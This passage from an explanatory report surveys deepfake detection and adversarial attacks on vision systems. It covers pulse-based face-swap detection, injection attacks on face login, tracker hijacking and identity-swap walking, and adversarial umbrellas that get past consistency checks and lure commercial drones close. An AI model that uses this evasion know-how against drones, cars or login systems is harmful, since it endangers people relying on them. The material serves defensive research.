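| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues: still faces | 67% | 31% |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues: talking faces, 10 seconds | 75% | 50% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues: scenes, 8–12 seconds | 64% | 57% |
| Xue and colleagues: scenes, about 7 seconds | 63% | 62% |
| *Can We Defend…?*: crisis events, "uncertain" allowed | 72% | 60% |

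The students scored 49% overall on stills and 63% on video. Movement may not explain all of this difference, because the fakes also differed in other ways. The still faces were generated entirely by a network, and the researchers had removed any with visible faults. The videos came from an older public collection made with several manipulation methods, some of which may have produced less convincing fakes. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), which reviews nine studies of still faces, also finds that untrained people are often near chance on high-quality fakes. In the meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, the difference between video and images was only four percentage points, and the margins of error overlapped.

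The evidence that movement itself helps viewers spot fakes is weak, because none of these studies compared a group shown a clip with a group shown a single frame from it. Natural movement in a face swap could even make viewers overlook a fault they would notice in a still.

### What a detector can compare between frames

Software can compare any two frames of a clip, whereas a viewer usually watches it at full speed. If a system creates a face separately for each frame, small differences in skin texture or around the edge of the face appear as *flicker*. A detector can align the faces in successive frames and measure what still changes. A slower fault is *identity drift*, in which the face gradually stops looking like the same person. To measure it, a detector uses a face recognition network to turn the face in each frame into a list of numbers, then calculates how far each list is from the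 first. Comparing only neighbouring frames could miss this, for the same reason a tracker can miss slow drift. Head turns and changes in lighting also affect the numbers, so the detector has to allow for some change before raising an alarm.

A detector can also check whether the mouth closes when the recording contains the sounds *p*, *b* and *m*, which are made with closed lips. Xue and colleagues removed the sound from their clips partly because many of the generated ones had obvious mismatches between sound and picture. Viewers who can hear a clip may therefore do better than the silent tests suggest, although a poor connection can also put genuine speech out of sync with the picture.

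Physics can predict exactly how some objects move. In video at 25 frames a second, a falling ball should drop 1.6 cm further between each pair of frames than between the previous pair, if air resistance is small. A detector that knows the scale of the scene can test this. Most clips show motion that is harder to predict, such as a person walking around a kitchen, who can speed up or turn at any time.

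These cues depend on faults in particular generators, and developers can fix those faults. Seibold and colleagues recount in *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* (2025) that some early systems were trained only on photographs of people with open eyes. Researchers could detect their output by its unnatural blinking, but training on faces with closed eyes would remove that cue. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues report that detectors based on features such as blinking, head position and lip movement have scored between 50 and 96% and need high-quality footage.

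### The pulse in the skin

Each heartbeat sends more blood into the skin of the face. Blood absorbs more light than the surrounding tissue, so the skin changes colour slightly. People can't see the change, but a camera can record it. Around 2020, several research groups concluded that synthesis destroys this signal. One of their detectors, FakeCatcher, measured colour changes in three regions of the face and used a neural network to classify the pattern.

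Seibold and colleagues tested this idea on newer face swaps. They filmed twelve people in a studio and measured the pulse of some of them with medical sensors. They then made 858 face swaps by training a network for each pair of people, and another 32 with DeepFaceLive, a program that swaps faces in real time. Their measurement had four main steps:

1. Find the same points on the face in every frame, and warp the frames so that the face stays still.
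2. Average the colour over the face, using ten seconds of video at a time.
3. Keep only changes that repeat between 0.7 and 3 times a second, or 42 to 180 beats a minute.
4. Subtract any rhythm that also appears in the background, which could come from the camera or from compression, and take the strongest remaining rhythm as the pulse.

In genuine videos, the heart rate estimated from the video differed from the sensor reading by 1.80 beats a minute on average. In the face swaps, it differed from the sensor reading of the driver, the person underneath the swapped face, by 1.85 beats for the trained networks and 3.24 for DeepFaceLive. The swapped faces had the driver's pulse because the software had copied the driver's appearance closely enough to preserve colour changes too faint to see.

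A detector that checks only for a plausible heart rate will therefore pass these videos. The older detectors may not have relied on the pulse at all. Seibold and colleagues cite an experiment in which colour changes faster than 4.68 times a second, or about 280 a minute, separated real videos from fakes better than changes at heartbeat speed did. No resting heart beats that fast, so the detector must have been using something else, such as noise left by the synthesis.

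The remaining cue is local blood flow. The pulse reaches different parts of a real face with different strength and timing, and a face swap may disturb that pattern even if it preserves the overall rhythm. In a preliminary experiment on part of their collection, Seibold and colleagues trained a network on maps of local blood flow and reached an AUC of 0.874 (guessing would score 0.5). If the scores for real and synthetic videos followed bell curves of equal width, this detector would catch about 49% of fakes while wrongly flagging 5% of real videos. Seibold and colleagues expect that attackers may learn to imitate the local pattern too.

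The experiment covered face swaps, whereas a fully generated person has no driver to supply a pulse. Clips of generated people are also often too short for this method, which requires at least ten seconds of video. The clips that Xue and colleagues used averaged seven seconds. In a preliminary analysis, shortening the window from ten seconds to five tripled the typical error. Compression can also erase the pulse from genuine footage, so a missing pulse doesn't prove that a video is fake.

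### From laboratory collections to ordinary footage

Like detectors of synthetic speech, video detectors can do much worse on material unlike their training data. In tests by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, the best detector for still faces was 97% accurate, but the better of the two video detectors was only 49% accurate on clips from a collection it had not trained on. It flagged 83% of the fakes, but also 86% of the genuine videos.

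*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) reports a much broader comparison of people and detectors. The researchers trained 32 detector designs on three collections, which gave 95 working detectors, and recruited 200 people. Half the people judged videos from DF40, a research collection in which most subjects face the camera. The other half judged home recordings and face swaps of those recordings. Volunteers had filmed the originals on their own devices while drinking coffee or opening cupboards. Both sets were half real and half fake, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers also combined the judgments on each video, giving more weight to the more accurate people and detectors.

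| Judge | DF40 | Home recordings |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on average | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| One detector, on average | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| People combined | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Detectors combined | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

About six people judged each video. If six people were each right 78.4% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote with ties broken at random would be right 92.9% of the time. For people who are right 74.3% of the time, the figure is 88.9%. The combined judgments almost exactly matched both figures. This suggests that each extra viewer added a lot, but it doesn't prove that the errors were independent, because the researchers averaged people's confidence ratings, which contain more information than votes.

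Combining detectors helped much less. On the home recordings, a majority vote of 95 independent detectors with an average accuracy of 53.7% would be right about 77% of the time, but the combined detectors were right only 60.7% of the time. They had 32 different designs but were trained on the same three collections, which probably gave them many of the same weaknesses. Choosing the best detector instead of an average one would have helped little on the home recordings, where all the detectors scored close to 50%.

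People mostly erred by accepting fakes and detectors by flagging genuine videos, so combining their judgments on DF40 worked better than using either group alone. On the home recordings, the detectors contributed so little that the combination was slightly less accurate than people alone. Software and listeners tended to fail on the same synthetic voices, so the value of a human check may depend on the medium and the quality of the recording.

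Chandra and colleagues (2025) built *Deepfake-Eval-2024* from material that people had encountered online, rather than from recordings that volunteers made for an experiment. It includes 45 hours of video from social media and from users of a detection service. Openly available video detectors had an AUC 50% lower on this material than on earlier test collections. Commercial detectors and detectors that the researchers retrained on the new material did better, but neither group matched specialist human analysts.

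### Checking a face at login

A bank or phone that uses face recognition must also check that the person is physically present. In a *presentation attack*, someone shows the camera a printed photograph, a video on a screen or a mask. Software can look for the texture of paper, the pixels of a screen or an unnatural lack of depth. Some phones add a sensor that measures the shape of the face, which defeats a flat photograph but might accept a well-shaped mask. A pulse check can catch a mask, which hides the skin, or a photograph, which has no pulse, but it may miss a replayed video of the real customer, which can contain a genuine pulse.

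In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an independent test of software that detects presentation attacks, such as photographs or masks shown to a camera. NIST tested 82 programs from 45 developers against nine kinds of attack. Some programs detected two or three kinds well, but none detected all nine. A supplier's high score against photographs is therefore little evidence that its software can detect masks. The tested software works from ordinary camera images, so the results don't apply to phones with depth sensors.

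In an *injection attack*, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a video file or a live face swap into the login software. There is no paper, screen or mask to detect, so the software also has to verify that the images came from the device's own camera. Asking the customer to turn their head or blink stops an old recording but not a live face swap, just as asking for random digits doesn't stop a cloned voice.

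### Light as a test

*Detecting Real-Time Deep-Fake Videos Using Active Illumination* (Gerstner and Farid, 2022) describes a way to test a video caller without asking them to do anything. The method changes the colour displayed on the caller's screen and checks whether the light reflected from the face changes with it.

The check works only if the screen provides a noticeable share of the light on the face. Suppose the reflected change is a tenth as large as the ordinary variation in the face's colour from frame to frame. Detecting it with reasonable confidence, at three standard errors, takes about 900 frames, or 36 seconds at 25 frames a second. If the caller sits further back and the reflection is half as strong, detection takes four times as long. Sunlight or a bright lamp also weakens the reflection.

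The pulse results suggest a more serious problem, because a face swap that preserves the faint colour changes of the driver's heartbeat might also preserve the light that the screen casts on the driver's face. The check would then pass an impostor sitting in front of the right screen, though Seibold and colleagues did not test this. The check should still catch recordings and any face swap that computes its own lighting.

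In *Noise-Coded Illumination for Forensic and Photometric Video Analysis* (2025), Michael, Hao and colleagues at Cornell University made lamps brighten and dim very slightly to protect genuine footage. The changes follow a secret pattern that looks like ordinary noise, and any camera at the event records it without the person filming having to do anything. Cameras can record changes in light that people don't notice, which the flickering lamp used against traffic signs also exploited.

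A simplified version shows how to recover the pattern. Let the code *c*ₜ be +1 or −1 at random in each frame. The brightness of one pixel is then

*I*ₜ = *A* + *Bc*ₜ + noise,

where *A* is the steady brightness and *B* is the small contribution that follows the code. Multiplying each frame by *c*ₜ and averaging cancels most of *A* and the noise, and leaves *B*. If the code changes a pixel by one brightness level and the noise has a standard deviation of five levels, 400 frames reduce the noise to a quarter of a level. Doing this for every pixel gives a rough second picture of the scene as the coded lamp lit it. If someone pastes in a figure from other footage, the figure doesn't follow the code and shows up as a dark patch. If someone cuts out a few seconds, the code jumps.

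The organisers have to install the lamps beforehand and keep the code secret, and strong daylight or heavy compression can obscure the signal. Footage without the code isn't necessarily fake, because it may come from a place without such lamps. The code also can't reveal that people staged an event in front of the lamps, because the recording itself is genuine.

### The Hong Kong video call

In February 2024, Hong Kong police described a fraud that none of the viewer tests quite reproduces. An employee in a multinational company's local office joined a video conference with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues, but who were all fake, according to the police. The employee made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million (roughly US$25 million). In May, the engineering company Arup confirmed that it was the victim and that the fraudsters had used fake voices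 and images.

A police superintendent said he believed the fraudsters had downloaded videos in advance and used artificial intelligence to add fake voices. If so, an unexpected question to one of the supposed colleagues might have exposed the fraud, because a prepared video can't respond to it. A live impostor with a face swap and a converted voice could answer, though perhaps not correctly. Neither the police nor Arup has published the footage, so nobody outside the investigation can test whether a detector would have flagged it. A simpler check would have been to hang up and call the financial officer on a number the company already had. That would work against either a prepared video or a live impostor, because it doesn't depend on how convincing the picture is.

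## Recorded driving and drone video: checks that compare one frame with the next

A car or drone that relies on one camera has no second source to compare with its video, so a check has to look for contradictions within the video itself. But ordinary video also produces many contradictions, because recognition software often changes its output between two frames that look the same to a person.

### How often the answer changes in honest video

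Shankar, Dave and colleagues measured the problem in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019). They collected groups of frames from ordinary videos that people had confirmed looked nearly identical, and counted a classifier as correct only if it labelled every frame in a group correctly. By that standard, the median classifier's accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on one collection and by 10 on another. A slight turn of the object or a little blur was enough to change the label, even though nobody had tampered with the videos.

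Those classifiers are old, but newer systems also give unstable answers. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, studied vehicles that pool their lidar data to detect objects together. They compared the boxes detected in each frame with those in the frame before, using the *Jaccard similarity*:

*J* = *M* / (*A* + *B* − *M*),

where *A* and *B* are the numbers of boxes in the two frames and *M* is the number that match. Without an attack, the similarity averaged about 0.8. Two frames with ten boxes each, nine of which match, would score 9/11, or 0.82, so roughly one box in ten had no counterpart in the next frame. Some of these changes are real, such as a car driving out of range, and others are detector errors. The similarity score does not separate the two.

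A camera that records 20 frames a second produces 72,000 frames an hour. If a check examines every frame and a driver will tolerate one false alarm an hour, the check can wrongly flag only one in 72,000 attack-free frames. To establish a rate that low with 95% confidence, a test would need about 216,000 independent attack-free frames with no false alarms. A detection rate measured on a few hundred attacks doesn't measure the false alarm rate, and designers usually have to miss more attacks to get fewer false alarms.

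### Predicting what the next frame should contain

Xiao, Deng and colleagues published AdvIT, one of the earlier checks, in 2019. It estimates how each part of the picture has moved between neighbouring frames and uses those movements to build an artificial version of the current frame. It then runs the recogniser on both the original and artificial frames and raises an alarm if the two outputs differ by more than a threshold.

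This check compares the recogniser's output on a frame with its output on a reconstruction made from neighbouring frames. It works against pixel changes that an attacker has calculated for one frame, because they are unlikely to survive the reconstruction. But a printed patch also appears in the neighbouring frames, so the reconstruction contains it too, and the recogniser may make the same mistake on both versions.

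You, Hau and Demetriou (2021), in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, applied a similar idea to false lidar objects. Their check, 3D-TC2, compares two independent accounts of the current frame:

1. A detector examines the current lidar points and draws boxes around the objects it finds.
2. A motion predictor examines only the previous 20 frames. It divides a map of the road into small cells and predicts what each cell should now contain, such as a vehicle, a pedestrian or background.
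3. The software lays the detector's boxes over the map and counts the predicted labels inside each box.
4. If the most common label differs from the detector's, the software raises an alarm.

Suppose an attacker injects a false car a few metres ahead, and its box covers 100 cells. The car was not there in earlier frames, so the predictor might label 95 of those cells as background, and the box would fail the check. If a real car has been approaching for several seconds, the predictor should label the cells in its box as "vehicle".

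You et al. tested this check on ten recorded drives of about 20 seconds each. They added a false car to each of 362 frames, 5 to 8 m ahead of the vehicle, close enough to affect its driving. One detector accepted 353 of the false cars as real, and the check flagged 348 of those, or 98.6%. The rate was 98.3% with a second detector.

The results were much worse for smaller objects. The check caught 57% of false pedestrians and 95% of false cyclists with one detector, and 47% and 46% with the other. You et al. attribute this to the motion predictor, which was about 77% accurate for pedestrians and 19% for cyclists. The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because the majority rule should have flagged nearly every real cyclist as well. In frames without an attack, only 1.2% of the cells inside that detector's cyclist boxes close to the car had the cyclist label. The paper's recall of 97% for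 cyclists is hard to reconcile with this.

The recall for cars was 91.8%, and the paper describes recall as covering both genuine and false objects. If so, the check must have scored below 91.8% on genuine cars, because it scored 98.6% on false ones, and it wrongly flagged more than 8% of genuine cars. With five genuine cars in view and independent errors, at least a third of frames would contain a false alarm.

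A system could suppress most of these by waiting for several alarms in a row, but the test injected each false object into only one frame. A false car that stays in place for a second would fill the predictor's 20-frame history, and the predictor might then include the car in its predictions. So the check is most useful when the object first appears, but that is also when an isolated alarm is hardest to tell from an ordinary error. You et al. planned to study longer injections later. They also expected the check to miss an object that an attacker had hidden from the moment it came into range, because the detector's reports would then be consistent over time.

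Some checks don't depend on history because they look for contradictions within one frame. A solid object blocks laser pulses, so it should cast a shadow with few or no lidar points behind it. You and colleagues cite detection rates of about 94% for two defences that use such shadows or related blocking patterns, only four percentage points below their own result for cars. A camera system can compare a detector's output with that of a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. A box labelled "pedestrian" should contain mostly pedestrian pixels. But both networks read the same image and may share weaknesses.

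### Learning what attacked video looks like

End-to-end driving systems may produce no boxes or tracks to check, so *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) presents a network trained to examine the camera images directly. The network takes six images, two successive frames from each of the left, centre and right cameras. It reduces each image to 64 numbers, compares the overlapping views from the three cameras, and compares the current frame with the previous one. It then classifies the current images as normal or as showing one of three attacks: blur caused by sound waves, coloured strips from electromagnetic interference, or small pixel changes that make detectors report objects that aren't there.

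The network classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. Sahu and colleagues recorded images in a driving simulator, along one route for training and another for testing, then added the attacks. The training data included all three types of attack, so the test did not measure whether the network would recognise a fourth type.

It is also unclear how much comparing frames over time contributed. Some samples paired an attacked frame with a normal one, and others paired two attacked frames. The network had to label only the current frame. A sudden change could mean that an attack had started or ended, and two similar frames could both be normal or both be under attack. To get every sample right, the network must have recognised what an attack looks like or detected disagreement between the cameras. For blur, comparing frames may be unnecessary, since a standard measure of image sharpness also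 caught every blurred sample, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%.

None of the 1,780 normal samples caused a false alarm, but with that many samples the true rate could still be as high as 0.17%, or about one false alarm every 30 seconds at 20 frames a second. The attacks were also not designed to evade the network. Sahu and colleagues argue that evasion would require sound or radio signals too precise to produce in practice. That is plausible for blur and coloured strips, but less so for the third attack, which changes the pixels directly.

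Yu and colleagues use the similarity between frames to identify which cooperating vehicles are sending false data. When the similarity to the last accepted frame drops below a threshold, the software divides the vehicles into two groups, detects objects from each group's data separately, and compares both results with that accepted frame. A vehicle that is repeatedly in groups that fail becomes a suspect. If *k* vehicles are sending false data and the grouping is random, the chance that a group contains none of them is about 1 in 2*ᵏ*. If a quarter of the groups pass, there are probably two such vehicles. The method needed about 2.5 comparisons per frame and restored detection precision to 79–87% of its level before the attack.

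The method depends on a large drop in similarity. Under attack the score rarely exceeded 0.3, but those attacks aimed to corrupt as many detections as possible. An attacker may need to change only one. In the earlier example with ten boxes in each frame, hiding one of the nine matched objects would lower the similarity from 0.82 to 0.73. That object could be a pedestrian in front of the car, and the attack would probably still pass a threshold that tolerates ordinary changes between frames. The method also assumes that the first frame is correct. If the attack has already begun by then, the system will compare later frames with a false reference.

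### Checking whether the movement fits the label

PercepGuard, the class-motion check by Man and colleagues, tests whether an object's label fits its sequence of bounding boxes, whereas the checks described so far test whether an object or image could follow from what came before. A pedestrian's box is tall and narrow and usually changes slowly, while an approaching car's box is wider and can grow quickly. If an attacker makes the detector label a person as a car, the boxes should still look like a person's.

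On recorded driving video, PercepGuard caught 99% of attacks that made the detector mislabel an object, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It isn't designed for attacks that leave the label correct but falsify something else, such as the object's distance or identity.

VOGUES, which Muller, Man and colleagues published in 2024, adds a check on how body parts move. One network locates a person's joints in each frame, and another scores whether the joints move together as a human body's would. The software raises an alarm if this score is too low or if the tracker's box and the detector's box overlap too little. An attacker has to keep the outputs of several networks consistent, which should be harder than fooling one network. In the original tests, the reported detection rate was 98.4%.

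### Sending a tracker the wrong way

Trackers are useful partly because they tolerate brief errors. An attack that hides an object has to succeed in 60 frames in a row to erase the object's track, but Jia and colleagues found it much easier to send the tracker in the wrong direction.

Their attack removes an object's true box and puts a false one slightly to the side, close enough for the tracker to match it to the same object. The tracker then estimates that the object has started moving sideways and predicts that it will continue. When the attack stops and the true box returns, the predicted position may be too far away to match it.

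The old track can then continue on its false course for up to 60 frames, or two seconds at 30 frames a second. The real object has no track until the detector has found it in six consecutive frames, which takes a fifth of a second. At 25 mph, a car travels 22 m in two seconds and about 2 m in a fifth of a second. Making a parked car appear to pull out is therefore likely to affect driving for longer than making the car ahead disappear from the tracker's list, unless the following car is very close to the one ahead.

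The attack needed two to three frames on average. With three attacked frames, it succeeded in almost every clip, while hiding the object for three frames succeeded in at most about 25%. A single attacked frame worked 30% or 50% of the time, depending on how much weight the tracker gave to new detections. An alarm that responds to missing detections would have about a tenth of a second of evidence, and detectors often miss real objects for that long.

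Jia and colleagues tested their attack on 20 clips, hand-picked from 100 random ones because they suited it. They altered the pixels in a small area on the back of a vehicle and counted an attempt as successful if the real object no longer matched any existing track when the attack ended. The high success rate therefore applies to favourable scenes and digital changes. On a real road, a printed patch would have to hide the true box while creating a false one in the right place, and later researchers questioned whether that was practical.

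### Swapping identities without changing the picture

*Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a person walks in such a way that the tracker assigns that person's identity to someone else. The attack requires no patch or altered pixels. A surveillance system tracking a suspect could then follow an innocent passer-by instead, and a car could predict a pedestrian's path from another person's history.

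The attack works because trackers assign identities by finding the best match for everyone at once. Suppose person A hurries up behind person B at 3 m per second and stops suddenly, 30 cm short. At ten frames a second, the tracker expected A to move another 30 cm, to the place where B is now. It expected B to be 27 cm ahead of A's actual position, 3 cm short of where B really is. The tracker can assign the identities in two ways:

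- If A and B keep their identities, the errors are 30 cm for A and 3 cm for B, a total of 33 cm.
- If they swap, the errors are 27 cm for A and zero for B, a total of 27 cm.

The swap has the smaller total distance, so the tracker selects it. Real trackers usually compare the overlap between boxes in the image rather than distances on the ground, but the principle is the same.

Wang and colleagues first ran simulations in which software calculated each step of the attacker's path. These paths fooled the tracker they were designed for in every run, and they fooled five other trackers in 45 to 93% of runs, depending on the tracker and the scene. When two simulated people crossed paths without an attack, the trackers mixed up their identities in at most 16% of runs.

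Then people tried simpler versions of the movement in front of real cameras, without seeing the tracker's output. The success rate reached 45%, while ordinary crossings caused mix-ups in 0 to 20% of cases. One person taking over the other's identity was enough to count as a success in these tests, while the simulations required a lasting swap of both identities.

The human performers never fooled one tracker, StrongSORT, in five of six test conditions, and fooled it in 15% of attempts in the other. But precisely calculated paths had fooled it in 77 to 85% of simulated runs, so it may have done well in the real tests as much because people walked imprecisely as because of its design. Different clothing also helped some trackers that compare people's appearance, and for one of them it reduced the attack's success rate at a simulated crossing from 37.5% to 17.5%. This protection is weaker when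 two people overlap in the image, because each person's box then contains part of the other.

A class-motion check would probably pass both people, since they are pedestrians and move like pedestrians. An alarm for identity changes would catch some attacks, but it would also go off when people crossed paths innocently. To tell an attack from an innocent crossing, a system needs evidence that doesn't depend on the path, such as a clear view of each person's face or clothing, or a measurement of who is closer to the camera.

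### An umbrella designed to look consistent over time

PercepGuard and VOGUES both did well in their original tests. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested them against an attacker who knew how they worked and used a patterned umbrella to draw in a drone that was using its camera to follow a person.

A drone of this kind judges distance by the size of the person's box in the image. If the box shrinks, the drone moves forward until the box returns to its original size. The umbrella's pattern makes the tracker draw the box around a small area of the umbrella instead of the whole person. If this false box is half as tall as the true one, the drone reacts as though the person were twice as far away and stops at about half the original distance.

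To get past the checks, Xie and colleagues designed some patterns so that the false box kept the proportions of a standing person and shrank gradually, as it would if the person were walking away. For VOGUES, the pattern also had to make the other networks output a false but steady position and posture for a person. They digitally added the patterns to recorded drone video and counted how often each check raised an alarm, averaging over four trackers.

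| Video | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| Person without an umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Person with a plain umbrella | – | 66.3% |
| Pattern that ignores the check | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Pattern designed to pass the check | 2.8% | 52.4% |

Xie and colleagues point out that PercepGuard flagged the redesigned pattern less often than its 5% false-alarm rate. That rate comes from earlier tests on driving video, where scenes are more complicated. On the kind of video used for the attack, the false-alarm rate was 0.7%, so an alarm was four times as likely during an attack as without one. This difference is little help because PercepGuard still missed 97% of attacks.

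PercepGuard checks whether an object's boxes move as expected for its class. It failed here because the tracker was following a pedestrian and the false boxes moved like a pedestrian's. The error was in the distance, which PercepGuard does not test.

VOGUES raised far more alarms, but it flagged the redesigned pattern less often than an ordinary umbrella. Any umbrella hides much of the body, so the detector's box may no longer match the tracker's, and the body parts are harder to find. If the designers relax the thresholds until ordinary umbrellas no longer raise alarms, the check will probably miss most attacks as well. If they keep the thresholds, the drone needs a safe response, such as stopping where it is, whenever it doesn't have a clear view of the person. A filming drone could probably stop without causing much trouble, but a car that braked for every umbrella would be a hazard.

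These VOGUES figures are less certain than the original ones. The published code did not include the body-movement network, so Xie and colleagues had to rebuild it. They also had to adapt a check meant for many objects to a tracker that follows one. They designed a separate pattern for each check, so the results don't show whether one pattern could pass both.

Patterns could be made to pass consistency checks with little loss of success. Xie and colleagues scored each pattern by averaging its success over stricter and looser definitions of a shrunken box. Making the patterns pass PercepGuard lowered the score from 78.7% to 76.8% for one tracker and raised it from 35.6% to 51.1% for another. Making them pass VOGUES never lowered a score by more than about ten percentage points.

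A third check, VisionGuard, looks for sudden changes in the vehicle's own movement. In a simulated flight, the attack drew the drone in smoothly enough to avoid an alarm at every threshold Xie and colleagues tried, including some at which normal tracking triggered one. The test used only one sequence with the attack and one without, each about 130 frames long, so it is weak evidence of how often VisionGuard would fail.

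### Whether people noticed the umbrella

Xie and colleagues also surveyed 200 people in the United States. They first showed them a video of someone holding an umbrella in a crowd on a dry day. The umbrella was not noticed by 116 people, while 65 noticed it but paid little attention, and 19 found it interesting. About 79% said there was nothing abnormal about using an umbrella when it wasn't raining.

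The participants then saw the attack umbrella alongside eight umbrellas from ordinary shops. Ten people (5%) picked it as the most suspicious, and three thought someone might use it for something illegal. It did not stand out as suspicious, since each umbrella would have received about 8% of the choices if everyone who found one suspicious had picked at random. It tied for third most eye-catching.

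The survey measured whether people found the umbrella suspicious, not whether they could tell that it was misleading a drone. Participants correctly saw it as an umbrella. During one test flight, the tracking box on the controller's screen visibly shrank onto a small part of the umbrella as the drone flew forward. A pilot watching the screen might notice this, but the survey did not test pilots, and people often use these drones to film themselves without watching a screen.

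### Three drones on sale

Xie and colleagues tested commercial drones in real flights using printed umbrellas, without knowledge of the drones' software. They flew each drone ten times.

| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Came within 9 m in 60% of flights and within 6 m in 30% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Came within 0.5 m in 60% of flights |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Came within 0.5 m in 80% of flights |

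The researchers demonstrated that an attacker could capture the drone with a net gun at 9 m. At half a metre, a person could hit it with the umbrella. The Mini 4 Pro never came that close. Xie and colleagues suspect that it checks the tracking in some way that the two lighter drones do not, but they could not inspect the software.

Ten flights give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. A drone fooled in six of ten flights might have a true failure rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The pattern itself seems to have caused the failures, because none of the drones reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten tests.

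Only one of the umbrellas fooled the commercial drones, and its pattern was not designed to pass consistency checks. The pattern contained a shape resembling a standing person, which may explain why it transferred to unfamiliar trackers. The flights show that commercial drones had the weakness, and the recorded video shows that an attacker with full knowledge of the tracker can get past published checks, but nobody has yet shown both with the same umbrella. A pattern that must fool a particular tracker and pass a particular check may transfer less well, which would give these checks some value against attackers who can't study the system first.

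### When the next frame depends on the last decision

In a recording, the camera follows the same path whatever the software outputs. If a misdirected tracker reports that a parked car is pulling out, a real car using that tracker might brake, which would change the parked car's size and angle in the next frame. The clips that Jia and colleagues used don't change in response to the tracker's output. Researchers call such tests *open-loop*, and tests in which the system's decisions affect its next input *closed-loop*.

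Xie and colleagues compared ordinary patterns with layered ones, which contained smaller and smaller decoys meant to keep the box shrinking as the drone approached. For one tracker, the scores on recorded video were similar, at 44.3% for the ordinary pattern and 50.8% for the layered one. They then tested printed umbrellas in a closed loop, with an experimenter carrying the drone forward until the box returned to its original size. The layered pattern brought the drone within half a metre in all seven trials, and the ordinary pattern never did. The recorded-video scores barely reflected this difference because the camera in a recording doesn't move closer when the box shrinks.

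Attacking more frames does not always cause more harm. Sahu and colleagues tested two end-to-end driving systems on a simulated route of just over a kilometre. They scored each system out of 100, based on distance covered and penalties for collisions and other violations. Under one setting of the false-object attack, the first system scored 23 when every frame was attacked, 1 when every fourth frame was attacked, and 60 when every eleventh was. The second system scored 74 without an attack, because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, but 100 under constant electromagnetic interference of medium strength. Chance probably explains part of this, since there was only one route. But timing also matters, because an error that might do nothing on an empty stretch of road can cause a crash at a junction.

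Recorded video also leaves out the consequences of false alarms. A test can count them, but the footage continues unchanged. If a real car brakes in response to one, every object around it appears to change speed, and the check has to judge these new movements.

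## Physical tests with several sensors: cameras, lidar and radar

A car with a second sensor can check a detection without waiting for another frame. A fake made for one sensor often leaves nothing for another to detect, because a camera measures light and colour while lidar and radar measure distance. Tests on real hardware show how well this protection works and have revealed attacks that exploit the way a system combines its sensors.

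### A projected person in front of two sensors

A lidar pulse travels to an object and back, so the distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light. An echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds comes from 30 m away, and a false pulse that arrives 10 nanoseconds before the real echo puts the point 1.5 m too close. A typical car radar sends a radio signal whose frequency rises steadily. The longer the echo takes to return, the more its frequency differs from the one the radar is sending by then, and this difference gives the distance. Movement also shifts the echo's frequency, which gives the speed. Khan and colleagues point out that radar produces a coarser picture than cameras or lidar.

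Suppose someone projects the image of a person onto the road 15 m ahead, as researchers have done in front of cars on sale. If the camera's detector reports a pedestrian, a cross-sensor check can test that report against the lidar:

1. Take the camera's box around the pedestrian.
2. Find the lidar points that fall inside the box when the software projects them into the image.
3. Count the points that are above the road surface and about 15 m away.
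4. Raise an alarm if there are too few.

A lidar with beams 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically would record about 150 points on an adult at that distance. It would record almost none on the projection, which has no body to stop the pulses before they hit the road. Radar would get no echo from the projection either, but people reflect radio waves weakly, so a missing radar echo is weaker evidence that no one is there.

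PhyScout, a defence published in 2024, formalises this search for conflicts between sensors. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to identify gross spoofing.

### Whether one sensor is enough to trigger braking

Once the check finds a conflict, the car still has to decide whether to brake. It could brake when either sensor detects an obstacle, or only when both do.

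| Scene | Camera | Lidar | Either can trigger braking | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real person | Detects | Detects | Brakes | Brakes |
| Projected person | Detects | Nothing | Brakes needlessly | Drives on safely |
| False lidar points | Nothing | Detects | Brakes needlessly | Drives on safely |
| Real person hidden from lidar | Detects | Nothing | Brakes | Fails to brake |
| Real object hidden from both | Nothing | Nothing | Fails to brake | Fails to brake |

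The choice also matters when nobody is attacking. Suppose the camera and lidar from the earlier example, which each independently miss 10% of obstacles, also each independently report a false obstacle in 1% of empty scenes. If either can trigger braking, the car misses 1% of obstacles and brakes in about 2% of empty scenes. If both must agree, it misses 19% of obstacles but brakes in 0.01% of empty scenes.

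With both the projected person and the person hidden from lidar, the camera detects a person and the lidar doesn't. No rule that uses only "detected" and "not detected" can make a car brake for one and ignore the other. As the theory of corrupted sensors predicts, a disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong.

The raw lidar points can help tell a projected figure from a real person hidden by a laser. With a projection, the lidar receives normal echoes from the road at and beyond the place where the body should be, which is good evidence that the space is empty. If an attacker has used a laser to hide a real person, the points in that direction will usually be missing or scattered at random. A car could therefore drive on when the road echoes are normal and slow down when the points are missing or scattered. To defeat this rule, an attacker would have to hide the person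 and also fake the echoes of an empty road convincingly, which requires precise control over individual lidar points.

### False objects on older and newer lidars

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, measured how much control an attacker has. Most earlier work used one older lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16, which fires its pulses in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore work out when the next pulse is due and send back a false echo at a chosen moment.

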